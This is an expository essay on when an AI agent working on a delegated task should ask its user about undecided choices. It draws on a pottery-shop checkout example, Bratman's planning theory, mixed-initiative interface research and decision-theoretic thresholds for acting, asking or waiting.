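# When an assistant should raise an undecided choice during a task

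## Open choices in delegated work and the times at which they can be raised

An open choice in delegated work is a decision that the task requires but the instructions don't settle. A joiner told to hang a door, for example, still has to find out or guess which way it should open. AI agents also face such choices now that they carry out long tasks from short written requests, and their designers have to decide how the agents should handle them. An agent can ask all its questions before it starts, ask each one when the work reaches that point, or choose for itself and report the choice afterwards. Questions at the start take up the person's time with matters that may never come up or that the person can't judge yet. Later questions interrupt whatever the person has since turned to, and a late answer can contradict what the agent has already done, so that it has to redo part of the job, which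 is known as rework.

Suppose a woman who sells pottery from a small shop wants to sell it online as well. She asks an agent, in one line, to build a checkout page, and leaves it to work. She did not say which currency the page should use, because she sells in euros and has never considered anything else. The page also has to state whether customers who return something get their money back or store credit. She has no policy on this, and in the shop she has dealt with the occasional cracked bowl case by case. Well into the work, the agent finds a problem that neither of them had in mind when she made the request. Two customers can have the last blue bowl in their baskets at once, and it can sell out while one of them is still typing in a card number. The page could refuse the later payment, accept it and promise a replacement, or hold the bowl for ten minutes for whoever opened the form first.

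### Unstated answers and undecided choices

The currency is an unstated answer, which is an open choice that the person has already decided but has not told the assistant. The refund rule is an undecided choice, one on which the person has not yet formed any intention. The two look the same to the assistant because the request mentions neither. When asked, the person can state the currency but still has to decide on the refund rule.

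The owner's currency is already settled when the agent asks about it, so she would give the same answer at the start of the job or at the end. The agent may not need to ask her, because her price labels or old invoices would show the currency. If it guesses dollars, the guess is wrong from the start.

If the agent asks her about refunds, she has to make up her mind, because she hasn't decided yet and no file contains the answer. What she says may depend on how the agent words the options, whether she has seen the page, or whether a customer returned something that week. She may also say that she doesn't know or that the agent should pick, and both are good replies. If the agent guesses store credit, it doesn't contradict anything she has decided, though she may come to dislike the choice.

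The difference matters a good deal when interpreting experiments. The easy way to test question-asking is to delete a detail from a complete task description and give that detail to a person or program playing the user. Such a test contains only unstated answers, so the timing of a question can change how much work the agent wastes but not the answer. With an undecided choice, timing might change both. The owner may reply carelessly if asked early and with better information if asked later, or may by then be leaning towards whatever the agent has built.

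The line between an undecided choice and an unstated decision is not always sharp. An owner with no refund policy might immediately answer "to the card, of course" when asked where refunds should go. By the definition, her choice was undecided until she answered, even though it was easy. A rough test is how she reacts when the agent guesses differently than she would have. She would say the agent had got it wrong if it listed prices in dollars, but if it gave refunds as store credit, she would say she hadn't thought about that.

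The clash over the last bowl is an undecided choice that neither party knows about at the outset, so no list of questions drawn up on the first morning will include it. How many choices are like this depends partly on the agent. One that knew more about online shops would have put stock on its list straight away. Better agents should therefore meet fewer surprises, though there is no reason to expect them to meet none.

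### Agents and trajectories

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It acts, looks at the result, and acts again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent by its function, which is to organise perception, state maintenance, reasoning, action and adaptation to feedback around one task objective. A single call to a language model that returns a reply and stops is not an agent, and neither is a fixed script that runs the same way whatever happens. The pottery shop needs a coding agent, which *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes as writing and repairing code by editing files, running commands and taking in the results. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples.

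The core loop of such a system takes only a few lines of code. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes one for robots, modeled on coding agents. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, gathers the context. The model reads it and names a tool, the harness runs the tool and appends the result, and the cycle repeats until the model sends a response that names no tool, which ends the task. Talking to the user is one of these tools and gets no special treatment. The agent can therefore ask the user a question at any turn, and doing so is the same sort of decision as opening a file.

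The growing record of a run is its trajectory. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes the trajectory after t steps as

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where aᵢ is the agent's i-th action and oᵢ is the observation that came back from the environment, such as the contents of a file or an error message. The trajectory starts empty. The agent then draws each action from a probability distribution, its policy π, which depends on the task x as the user specified it and on the trajectory so far:

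aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ).

In the shop example, x is the owner's one-line request, which stays fixed. Anything she says later is an observation. Suppose the agent asks the refund question at step k and gets a reply at once, and let d be the first step whose content depends on that reply. If k is smaller than d, the agent has built nothing that her answer could contradict, but it has little to show her because the trajectory is still short. If k equals d, the agent is asking at the last step where it can still avoid rework. If k is larger than d, some of the steps in between rest on a guess, and the agent must redo them if her answer contradicts it. The step d comes almost immediately for the currency and later for refunds. For the last bowl, the agent doesn't learn where d is until it reaches that step.

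Anthropic's January 2026 guidance on testing agents distinguishes the trajectory, the record of a run that it also calls a transcript or trace, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. A tester who scores only outcomes cannot distinguish an agent that asked about refunds from one that guessed correctly. The tester has to read the trajectory to find out when the agent asked a question.

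### The possible times

Along the trajectory there are four times at which an agent can raise an open choice.

An agent that asks upfront sends the owner a list of questions before it starts work, covering currency, refunds, which countries she ships to, and whether customers need an account. She answers them in one sitting, with the job fresh in her mind, and the agent can then work without her. But the agent can only ask about the choices it foresees, and the owner has to decide on a refund policy before she has seen the page.

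A planned checkpoint is a pause that the owner and the agent both know about in advance, for instance after a draft of the page runs but before it takes real money. The agent holds its questions until then. The owner can set aside half an hour and answer them with the work so far in front of her. In the meantime the agent has to leave gaps or fill them provisionally, so checkpoints lead to some rework but fewer interruptions.

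Asking when reached means asking the person only when the next step depends on the answer. If the agent did not foresee the trouble over the last bowl, this is the earliest it can ask. The agent asks only what the work requires, and it can say exactly what depends on the answer. However, the progress of the work determines when the question comes, so the owner may be busy loading a kiln.

The agent can also choose store credit, finish the page, and say so in its closing report. The owner is never interrupted and gets a working page to react to. This works only if she reads the report and the agent mentions the choice in it, which it won't do if it never noticed that it was choosing. It also depends on how easily she can reverse the decision. Changing the refund rule takes a minute before launch, but it is harder once forty customers have bought under the old terms.

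An agent can handle different choices differently. It could take the currency from the price labels and report it, wait until the checkpoint to ask about refunds, and ask about the bowl when it finds the problem.

Whether the agent keeps working while it waits is a separate decision. A blocking question stops its work until the answer comes, while a non-blocking question lets it continue with other parts of the task. If the owner is away from her phone for two hours, a blocking question about refunds delays the work by two hours, but with a non-blocking one the agent can work on the address form and the email receipt. A non-blocking question works for refunds because little else on the page depends on the refund choice, but it works badly for the currency, which affects the prices, the tax and the payment set-up.

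A question tool that returns only when the user has replied blocks every later step in the loop. For a question to be non-blocking, the tool has to return at once, and the harness has to add the reply to the context whenever it arrives. This saves the agent time, but the message interrupts the owner just as much as a blocking question would. Some designs might also provisionally choose store credit while the question is open. This is close to choosing and reporting, except that the owner hears of the choice while it is still easy to change.

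### Where the idea of mixed initiative came from

Researchers studied who should take the lead in a conversation with a computer long before language models existed. They use the term mixed-initiative interaction for joint work in which either the person or the system may take the lead, ask or act, as the situation requires. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term to 1970 and report that it still had no agreed definition. Carbonell (1970), in *AI in CAI*, used it for the dialogue of SCHOLAR, a tutoring program in which both the student and the program could ask and answer questions.

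SCHOLAR stored its knowledge of South American geography as a network of linked facts, which it used to generate questions, replies and corrections. Carbonell and Collins (1974) print a sample session in which the student asks to hear something about Peru before answering the program's last question. The program lists some facts, then invites the student either to answer that question or to ask a new one. The program's question is in effect non-blocking. But SCHOLAR asked questions to teach and test, using facts it already held to mark the replies, and none of its work depended on a decision that only the student could make.

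By 1999 the term "mixed initiative" was used well beyond teaching. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, appeared during a public dispute over whether software agents should take over tasks entirely or leave the user in control. In her introduction, Marti Hearst offered mixed initiative as a way to resolve the dispute, with each party contributing what it does best at the most appropriate time.

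*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of dialogue systems for search, summarises four levels of mixed initiative distinguished by James Allen of the University of Rochester. The lowest is unsolicited reporting, in which one party tells the other something important as it arises. For example, the agent mentions that stock can run out during payment. In subdialogue initiation, the agent opens a short exchange to clear up a point, such as a question about refunds, and then gives the lead back. In fixed subtask initiation, it keeps the lead for a predefined part of the job, such as connecting the payment provider, and asks whatever it needs until that part is done. In negotiated mixed initiative, the parties negotiate who leads on what. The owner and the agent might agree that she decides anything to do with money and it decides the layout.

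The same survey reports that clarification made up 27 per cent of the interactions in Allen's study of people planning together, more than any other type of mixed-initiative interaction. Stopping to ask is evidently ordinary among human planners. The figure does not show how many of those questions concerned something the other person had already decided.

Allen's levels grade how much initiative a party takes, but not when it should take it. Jiang and Arkin treat timing separately. They call a system reactive if a predefined event triggers its intervention, deliberative if it weighs costs and benefits given the person's state and the task (the approach of Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles), and hybrid if it does both.

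Some of this tradition assumed that the person already had the answers. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) describes a telephone service that needs a size, a topping and a crust for each pizza. If a caller answers the question about size by asking for sausage, the program records the topping, asks for the size again, and later skips the question about topping. The paper counts thirteen ways to supply the three items, one in a single utterance, six in two and six in three, all of which can produce the same order. The model treats each item as either supplied or missing, so it cannot represent a caller who is undecided between sausage and pepperoni and wants to hear the price first.

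### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophers of action, most notably Michael Bratman, have asked why a sensible planner leaves anything open. They study partial plans, which fix an end and some steps and leave other steps for later. Their arguments can show that an undecided choice is a normal part of planning rather than a fault in the instructions, but they don't settle when an agent should raise it. Cost-benefit theory can settle this using the value of information, which is the expected gain from knowing an answer before acting, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities and the costs. Mathematical models of waiting extend the calculation to a person who serves several agents and cannot answer them all immediately. Their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about how often questions arrive and how long replies take.

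Experiments on interruption measure the kind of disruption a question causes the owner while she works at her kiln. A common measure is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the interrupted task. Researchers can compare the lag after interruptions in the middle of an activity with the lag after interruptions at a breakpoint, a moment between two units of activity when the person has little to hold in mind. These experiments don't measure whether the owner's refund policy was good.

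Some experiments on AI agents supply a missing detail at different points in a run and compare the results. This isolates the effect of a late answer, though mostly for answers that already existed when the run began. Other experiments test whether an agent notices a gap and asks about it. User studies, in which people work with systems that pause or speak up, offer a better chance to observe someone making a decision, though usually on a task the experimenter picked. Records of coding agents in daily use cover real projects with real stakes, and they show when agents asked questions and when people interrupted. But nobody assigned those times at random, and agents may well have asked more often on harder jobs.

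## The philosophical argument that plans are filled in as action proceeds

According to the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention, a shop owner who orders a checkout page before she has a refund policy is planning in the ordinary way. Bratman developed the theory in papers from the early 1980s and in a book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He doesn't discuss when an assistant should ask questions, but his theory explains how a person can have settled one thing and not yet another. That explanation can be used to argue for asking late, and also to reply to that argument.

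### Intentions as parts of partial plans

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that intentions settle questions in a way desires don't. "We are planning creatures," he writes, in reply to the many philosophers who had treated an intention as a combination of a desire and a belief. He can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today without being irrational, even if he knows he can't do both, but he can't sensibly intend both. Once he intends to do one, he can make other decisions on the assumption that the question is settled.

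In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) asks, "Why don't we just cross our bridges when we come to them?" and gives two reasons for settling some things in advance. First, deliberation takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions.

Neither answer calls for a complete plan. In Bratman's example, he can intend to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday before deciding when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport, though he must eventually decide both. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent and added another reason for leaving gaps. Agents have limited knowledge as well as limited time, and the world changes in ways they can't anticipate, so a highly detailed plan for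 the far future is often not worth making.

A plan can be partial because it covers only some hours of the day. It can also set a goal and leave the means for later, which Bratman and colleagues call structural partiality. In their example, a planner decides to pick up a book at the bookstore without choosing a route or deciding whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. The pottery seller's missing refund rule is a gap of this kind.

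### Consistency, means-end coherence and stability

Bratman holds that a rational planner's plans must be consistent with each other and with her beliefs, so that she could carry them all out if her beliefs were true. Her plans must also be means-end coherent. As time passes, she has to fill them in with subplans at least as extensive as she believes the plan *now* requires. The "now" means that the same incomplete plan can be coherent at one time and incoherent later. A man with a Sunday flight can have a coherent plan on Tuesday without knowing how he will reach the airport, but his plan is incoherent if he still doesn't know an hour before departure.

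The two demands work together when he fills the gap in his plan. Because he has settled on the flight, he needs to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and can ignore everything else he might do on Sunday. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering its merits. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost.

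Philosophers disagree about whether these are demands of rationality. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) takes up a sceptical challenge developed by Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, and concedes that the usefulness of planning doesn't fully explain why the norms bind in each particular case. This dispute matters little to the question of when to ask, because the shop owner has to cope with limited time and the need to coordinate whichever side is right.

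Plans also need some stability. Suppose a woman has decided on the theatre over a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than she expected. Reconsidering would take time, and she may have arranged the rest of her evening around the play. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable for her to go in, even if she would have chosen differently if she had thought it through again. Stability also helps other people, since it is easier to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such plans.

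### The filter on new options

In the design by Bratman and colleagues, existing plans limit how much the agent has to think about. One component proposes ways to fill gaps in the agent's plans, and another proposes options in response to changes in its surroundings. A compatibility filter removes any option that conflicts with what the agent already intends, and the agent weighs only the rest. Because the filter alone would make the agent miss some good opportunities, the design includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent still considers a conflicting option.

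The paper illustrates the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets off to fix a dead display and brings a replacement tube. In one version, she finds that the terminal's contrast is set too low. Turning it up conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. In another version, she finds that the old tube can be repaired. After a complicated comparison, she concludes that repair is slightly better, but she would have done better overall by fitting the new tube and going on to the next job. A designer can avoid this kind of wasted thought by making the override less sensitive, but Rosie will then miss more cases where reconsidering is worthwhile, as it was with the contrast.

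Cariani's recent paper *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* returns to this design and explains why such errors are unavoidable. The override has to take less effort than full deliberation, or it saves nothing, and if it could predict the outcome of deliberation perfectly, there would be no need to deliberate. Cariani finds the existing rules for reconsideration either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting prospect is valuable enough in some single respect, one the agent can check with almost no effort.

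An assistant has a similar problem whenever it learns something that bears on a decision its user has already made. If it asks her about this, it is asking her to reconsider, and most of the effort involved is her thinking. When a choice is still undecided, she has no earlier decision to reconsider.

### From an unformed intention to a later question

The argument for asking about a choice when the task reaches it starts from the owner's plan on the first morning. She has settled on an end, selling online, and one means, a checkout page. She has no refund policy, but her plan is coherent by Bratman's standard because she doesn't yet believe she needs one to go on.

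She already has an intention about the currency that an upfront question could uncover, but she has none about refunds. Asking her about refunds upfront therefore makes her decide before her plan requires it.

She also decides with only the knowledge she has that morning, before she has learned, for instance, what the payment company charges for refunding a card. The strength of this step of the argument depends on how much there is to learn. If nothing she learns during the work bears on refunds, waiting won't improve her answer. Waiting won't help much either if she is choosing between options that attract her equally, as Bratman notes people sometimes do.

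Some choices will never arise. The agent might ask upfront whether to charge a flat fee for foreign shipping or charge by weight. If the owner learns two days later that her courier won't insure pottery across borders, she may drop foreign sales, and the thought she gave to the fee is wasted. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that people in unstable surroundings often abandon intentions without reconsidering them, and that Bratman's theory, which stresses stability, also needs a norm of flexibility. More early answers would probably go unused when a task's surroundings are unstable.

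The stability of intentions is another reason to delay. Once the owner has said "store credit", she has an intention, and by default she won't reopen it. The agent will also build on it and tend to pass over options that conflict with it. If card refunds later turn out to be free, neither of them may think to reconsider, so a premature decision can last longer than it should. This part of the argument is speculative, since a reply she gave to get through a list of questions may not bind her as a considered plan would.

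Other things being equal, then, the agent should wait to ask about an undecided choice until the next step depends on the answer. But when the owner already has an answer and hasn't stated it, the theory gives the agent reason to find out early, from her files if it can. Her preference for euros, for example, is already part of her plan and excludes some options. An agent that doesn't know about it may spend effort on options she would immediately dismiss.

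### Coordination and settling things in time

There is often a reason not to wait, because coordination is half of Bratman's explanation for why people plan. If his spouse is meeting him when he lands in San Francisco, he can wait until Sunday to choose between the cab and the bus, but she needs to know his arrival time before then. A detail that other people or other steps rely on has to be settled early enough for them to use it, even if he would know more by waiting.

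Suppose the potter's sister is having cards printed with the terms for returns, to go into every parcel, and the printer wants the text on Wednesday. The agent won't reach the refund notice until Friday, and it hasn't been told about the cards. If it waits to ask about the terms until its own next step depends on them, it will ask two days late. An agent can work out which of its own steps depend on a choice, but it can't see the owner's other plans unless she mentions them.

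Means-end coherence also sets a deadline for choosing means. In the 1988 design, the agent may reason about means at any point until its plan is in danger of becoming incoherent, and then it must. Other steps may have to happen between a decision and the step that uses it, such as opening an account with a payment company that takes three days to approve new shops. If e is the earliest moment at which anybody's next step depends on an answer, and the owner needs a time w to think and reply, the agent has to ask by e − w. If the agent waits to ask until it reaches the choice, it will be on time only if w is close to zero or it has other work to do while it waits.

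Open choices can also interact. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book, which could be paid for by card. Leaving the payment method open preserves both plans, but someone who later leaves the card at home may not notice that she can no longer carry out both. An agent that asks about each choice separately as it comes up can lead its user into a combination she would have rejected if she had seen the choices together.

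### When one party plans and another executes

A traveller planning his own trip notices that he needs a way to get to the airport and then chooses one. In delegated work, different people or systems may do these two jobs. The agent sees that the page needs a refund rule, but the owner has to supply it. She may not realize that it's time to decide, and the agent may not know what else the decision affects.

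*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) extends the theory of partial plans to several agents with a formal model called SharedPlans. In its main example, Kate and Dan cook a dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Each can begin with a partial plan. Kate, for instance, might have decided on mushroom puffs but not chosen a recipe. She and Dan needn't know the details of each other's dishes, but if both want the same pan at the same time, one of them has to raise the conflict. They must both know how they are going to make the dessert.

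The model separates two attitudes that someone planning alone doesn't need to distinguish. Kate *intends to* make the appetiser, which commits her to working out how. She *intends that* Dan be able to make the lasagna, which doesn't require her to plan his cooking but does commit her to avoiding conflicting intentions and give her a reason to help him. On this account, a good assistant would intend to build the page and also intend that the owner's wider plans succeed. The second intention would give it a reason to ask whether anyone else needs the refund terms before Friday.

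The model suggests that the agent building the checkout page needn't consult the owner about some open choices, such as how it arranges its files. Like Kate's choice of recipe, that is a detail of its own part of the work. The agent should speak up about a conflict when it detects one, as with the pan. Refund terms are harder to classify. The owner's request is closer to what Grosz and Kraus call contracting out, as when Kate has someone else change the oil in her car, than to Dan's sharing the work on the dessert. In Grosz and Kraus's formal treatment, the hirer's plan contains the act of contracting in place of the steps of the job. The owner's plan may therefore contain only "get the agent to build the page," with no step that would prompt her to think about the refund terms, although they will bind her and not the agent.

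Grosz and Kraus specify what collaborators must believe and intend, but leave open much of how they reach that state, including when one should tell the other something. In *Group planning with time constraints* (2013), Hadad, Kraus and colleagues tested one version of that question with a working SharedPlans system. Two simulated rescue robots planned a joint mission while carrying it out, and some of one robot's actions had to wait for actions of the other. Under one policy, a robot committed early to a time for an action its partner was waiting on and announced it. Under the other, it committed only when its partner asked. Announcing early may force the robots to renegotiate, while announcing late may hold up the partner's planning.

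Over 140 randomly generated missions, robots that waited to be asked (late commitment) succeeded significantly more often than robots using early commitment. The difference was clearest when each robot finished planning one action before starting on the next. In that case, with five or six dependencies between the robots, 88 per cent of missions succeeded under late commitment and 53 per cent under early commitment. When the robots planned the top level of the mission first, early commitment did slightly better at that number of dependencies, with 88 per cent of missions succeeding compared with 84 per cent under late commitment. When there were no dependencies between the robots, the two policies did not differ significantly under either planning order.

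This is consistent with the coordination argument, even though waiting helped when one robot depended on the other, because the robots stopped waiting and committed themselves when a partner needed to know. The arrangement worked because the robot in need knew which robot to ask. The potter's sister, by contrast, would ask the potter about the returns terms, and the agent wouldn't hear about it. The robots were also settling schedules, not refund policies.

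### Least-commitment planning

Research on automated planning has a formal counterpart to the idea of leaving things open. A least-commitment planner postpones a decision until a constraint forces it. Weld (1994), in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, describes the underlying method as refinement, in which the program builds a plan by gradually adding actions and constraints. In the notation of *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, which covers one common family of these programs, a partial plan is a tuple

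⟨A, L, O, B⟩,

where A is a set of actions, L records which action supplies a condition that another needs, O holds the ordering constraints, and B restricts the values of anything the plan still leaves variable.

Take three actions for the shop: N(r) adds a returns notice with refund rule r, T applies the shop's page template, and P publishes the page. The planner begins with

- A = {N(r), T, P}
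- L = {N supplies "the page shows a notice" to P}
- O = {N before P, T before P}
- B = {r is money back or store credit}.

The planner hasn't decided whether N or T comes first, because nothing yet depends on their order. Suppose it then finds that applying the template wipes any text already on the page. If T ran between N and P, the shop would publish a page without a notice. Since T also has to come before P, the planner adds "T before N", which leaves only the order T, N, P. A planner that had guessed N, T, P at the start would have had to change the order.

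The refund rule r is still open. If the planner later adds a payment service that can't return money to cards, it can rule out money back, which leaves store credit. If no such constraint turns up, any permitted value of r satisfies the goal, so the program can pick either. The owner's situation differs from this formal model because she may care a great deal which rule she gets, even though both would give her a working page. A constraint can also force her to choose a rule without determining which one.

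Veloso and Stone (1995), in *FLECS*, report evidence against the view, once held by many researchers, that delayed commitment is the best strategy for most planning problems. Their program can switch between delaying decisions about the order of steps and making them eagerly. When it commits to a step, it simulates carrying the step out, so it can base later choices on the updated situation. Eager planners did better when the hard part was choosing the right action, while delay suited problems in which steps interfered with each other. Tsuneto and colleagues (1996), in *Commitment Strategies in Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, similarly found that always delaying and always committing early each worked well in some domains. A strategy that chose between them according to how many branches each would add to the search worked well in a wider range of domains.

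An agent that provisionally builds the page with store credit offers the owner a similar benefit, since she can decide with the page in front of her. But the planning programs made their commitments in simulation, where undoing them took only some computing time. If the agent has to undo store credit after the cards have gone to the printer, somebody has to pay for new cards.

### What needs measurement

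The philosophical argument shows that asking about an undecided choice upfront may make a person decide sooner than her plan requires. It also shows that the latest time for the decision is just before anyone's next step depends on it. The argument doesn't determine the best time within that period, which depends on how much people learn about a choice while the work goes on, how many of the choices an agent foresees never need to be made, and how often people change or regret an early answer. It also depends on how much an interruption burdens them and how much work a late answer spoils, which cost-benefit theory can weigh against each other.

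An agent's designer also doesn't need to find the best time to ask in every case. Bratman thinks a reflective person shouldn't keep to a general habit when breaking it would obviously be better this time. He conjectures that someone designing a machine can instead build in whatever general strategy of reconsideration works close to best over the long run. A designer could choose a policy for asking questions in the same way, accepting some needless interruptions and some late questions. To compare policies, the designer would need to know how often each kind of error occurs with real users and how much trouble it causes them.

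## Cost-benefit theory of acting, asking and leaving a matter open

An assistant needs a common scale to weigh needless interruptions against wrong guesses. Decision theory provides one by giving each possible outcome a number, its utility, and averaging the utilities, weighting each by how likely its outcome is. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz used this method to work out when a calendar program should act for its user, ask first or do nothing. Mutlu still teaches this analysis in a university course on interaction design, as a choice between "act", "ask" and "wait".

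### Agents and direct manipulation

Horvitz was responding to the dispute over whether software agents should take over people's tasks. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two public debates on this question. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, change them in small reversible steps and see the result at once. He wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do and feel in control of it, so that they would take responsibility for their decisions. One of his examples was a chart of 4,700 juvenile justice cases, in which odd lines that looked like a bug turned out to represent young people brought in on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything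 a person might notice in such a chart.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory replied that people have more to keep track of than they can manage and already cope by delegating to students and assistants. She described software agents as programs that know their user's preferences, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else.

Shneiderman later added a story about his autofocus camera, which a colleague had used to photograph one of the debates. The colleague pointed it at the stage, but it focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman discovered this only when he went through the slides, almost all of which were unusable. He took part of the blame for not instructing his colleague properly, and suggested that the manufacturer might share it because the design gave too little feedback.

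Horvitz wanted to combine automation with direct manipulation. He thought agents often went wrong because they misjudged users' goals, acted at bad moments and gave too little weight to the downsides of their actions. He proposed twelve design principles and illustrated them with a program called LookOut.

### LookOut and the principles about timing

LookOut ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Its developers had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to edit. If the probability was lower, it asked whether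 the user wanted this, either in a dialog box or through an animated character that spoke. If the probability was lower still, it did nothing unless the user clicked to start it.

Four of Horvitz's principles concern when an assistant should speak up. The assistant should consider what the user is paying attention to, and compare the benefit of acting now with the benefit of waiting until it would distract the user less. It should use dialog to resolve important uncertainties, while taking into account that it may bother the user needlessly.

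An assistant should also limit the harm a bad guess can do. In LookOut, for instance, if the user didn't respond to a question, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help, or when it heard a sound such as "hmmm". LookOut could safely drop a question because the user could always make the appointment by hand. An agent building a checkout page can't treat silence about refunds the same way, because the page will eventually need a refund rule.

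The fourth principle is to do less when unsure, so that the user has less to undo. If LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. The agent in the pottery shop could similarly write the parts of the returns notice that are the same under either rule, such as the address for parcels, and leave the sentence about refunds blank.

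### The thresholds for acting and asking

Let p be the probability that the user wants some action, given the evidence. Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are then

EU(act) = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

EU(no act) = p · u(no act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(no act, unwanted).

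Each of these is a straight line when plotted against p. Acting is better at high probabilities and doing nothing is better at low ones, and the lines cross at a threshold p*. Write F for the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, which is u(no act, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Write M for the loss from failing to act when the user does want it, which is u(act, wanted) − u(no act, wanted). Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for p gives

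p* = F / (F + M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the system should act whenever p is above 0.5. If an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a missed one, it should act only when p is above 0.9.

Asking adds another line, with its own utilities:

EU(ask) = p · u(ask, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(ask, unwanted).

Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the action, but much better if the user doesn't. Asking can therefore be the best option when the probability that the user wants the action is in a middle range. Below that range, doing nothing is best, and above it, acting is best.

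| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The expected utilities simplify to p for acting, 0.9 − 0.7p for doing nothing and 0.7 + 0.1p for asking. Doing nothing and asking are equally good at p = 0.25, and asking and acting are equally good at about p = 0.78. The system should ask when p is between these values. At p = 0.4, for example, the expected utility is 0.74 for asking, 0.62 for doing nothing and 0.40 for acting. If the system couldn't ask, it would switch from doing nothing to acting at about p = 0.53.

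The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else, a needless question is worse for her. Lowering the utility of an unwanted question from 0.7 to 0.5 narrows the range for asking to between 0.4 and about 0.71, and if the utility falls below 0.225, asking is never the best option. In Horvitz's examples, the threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted window is more disruptive, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is worse. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the two thresholds. Horvitz points out that picking a threshold directly implicitly assumes some set of utilities.

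This analysis needs some changes to fit delegated work. In LookOut, p is the probability that the user has a certain goal. For the shop's currency, p can be the probability that the owner wants euros, which is a fact the agent might get wrong. But on the first morning there is no fact about whether she wants store credit. The agent could estimate the chance that she would accept store credit after thinking about it, but that chance may depend on when the agent asks and what it shows her.

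Doing nothing also means something different when the task can't be finished without a decision, because the agent can leave the matter open only for a while. Mutlu's version of the third option is closer to this, since the system silently gathers information while it waits, and it may wait because the moment is bad or because it is unsure.

### When users were ready for help

An offer of help can come too soon, even when the user wants it. To find out when people were ready for one, Horvitz had LookOut record how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. This time increased with message length, slowly at first, then steeply, and then leveled off, roughly following a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. The plot for one user covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes and delays of up to ten seconds.

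LookOut used a default delay based on these studies and could fit a new curve to an individual user's habits. Horvitz suggests either making the utilities depend on how long the user has been reading, or leaving the thresholds unchanged and delaying the offer until the user is likely to be ready.

The study shows that a program can learn something useful about timing just by watching its users. However, those users were reading the message that the offer concerned, so the delay measured how long they needed to take it in. The potter will usually be doing something unrelated when the agent's question arrives, so the agent can't tell from the length of a message when she is free.

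### The value of information

In Horvitz's framework, the designer directly assigns a utility to asking. Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966) offers a way to calculate that utility from what the answer would change. Howard imagines a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and considers how much it should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. Without the spy, the company has to balance its chance of winning against its profit if it wins. With the spy's report, it can bid just below the rival, or stay out if that price wouldn't cover its costs. It should pay at most the difference between its expected profit with the report and without it.

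For a question q with possible answers y, and actions a that the agent might take afterwards, the value of information is

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_a EU(a | y) − max_a EU(a).

The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the expected utility of the best action now. According to lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, the value can't be negative, can't exceed the value of perfect information (which removes all uncertainty), and is zero if the decision-maker would do the same thing whatever the answer. The agent might have no idea whether the potter prefers refunds or store credit, for example, but if her payment service can only issue store credit, her preference makes no difference to the page.

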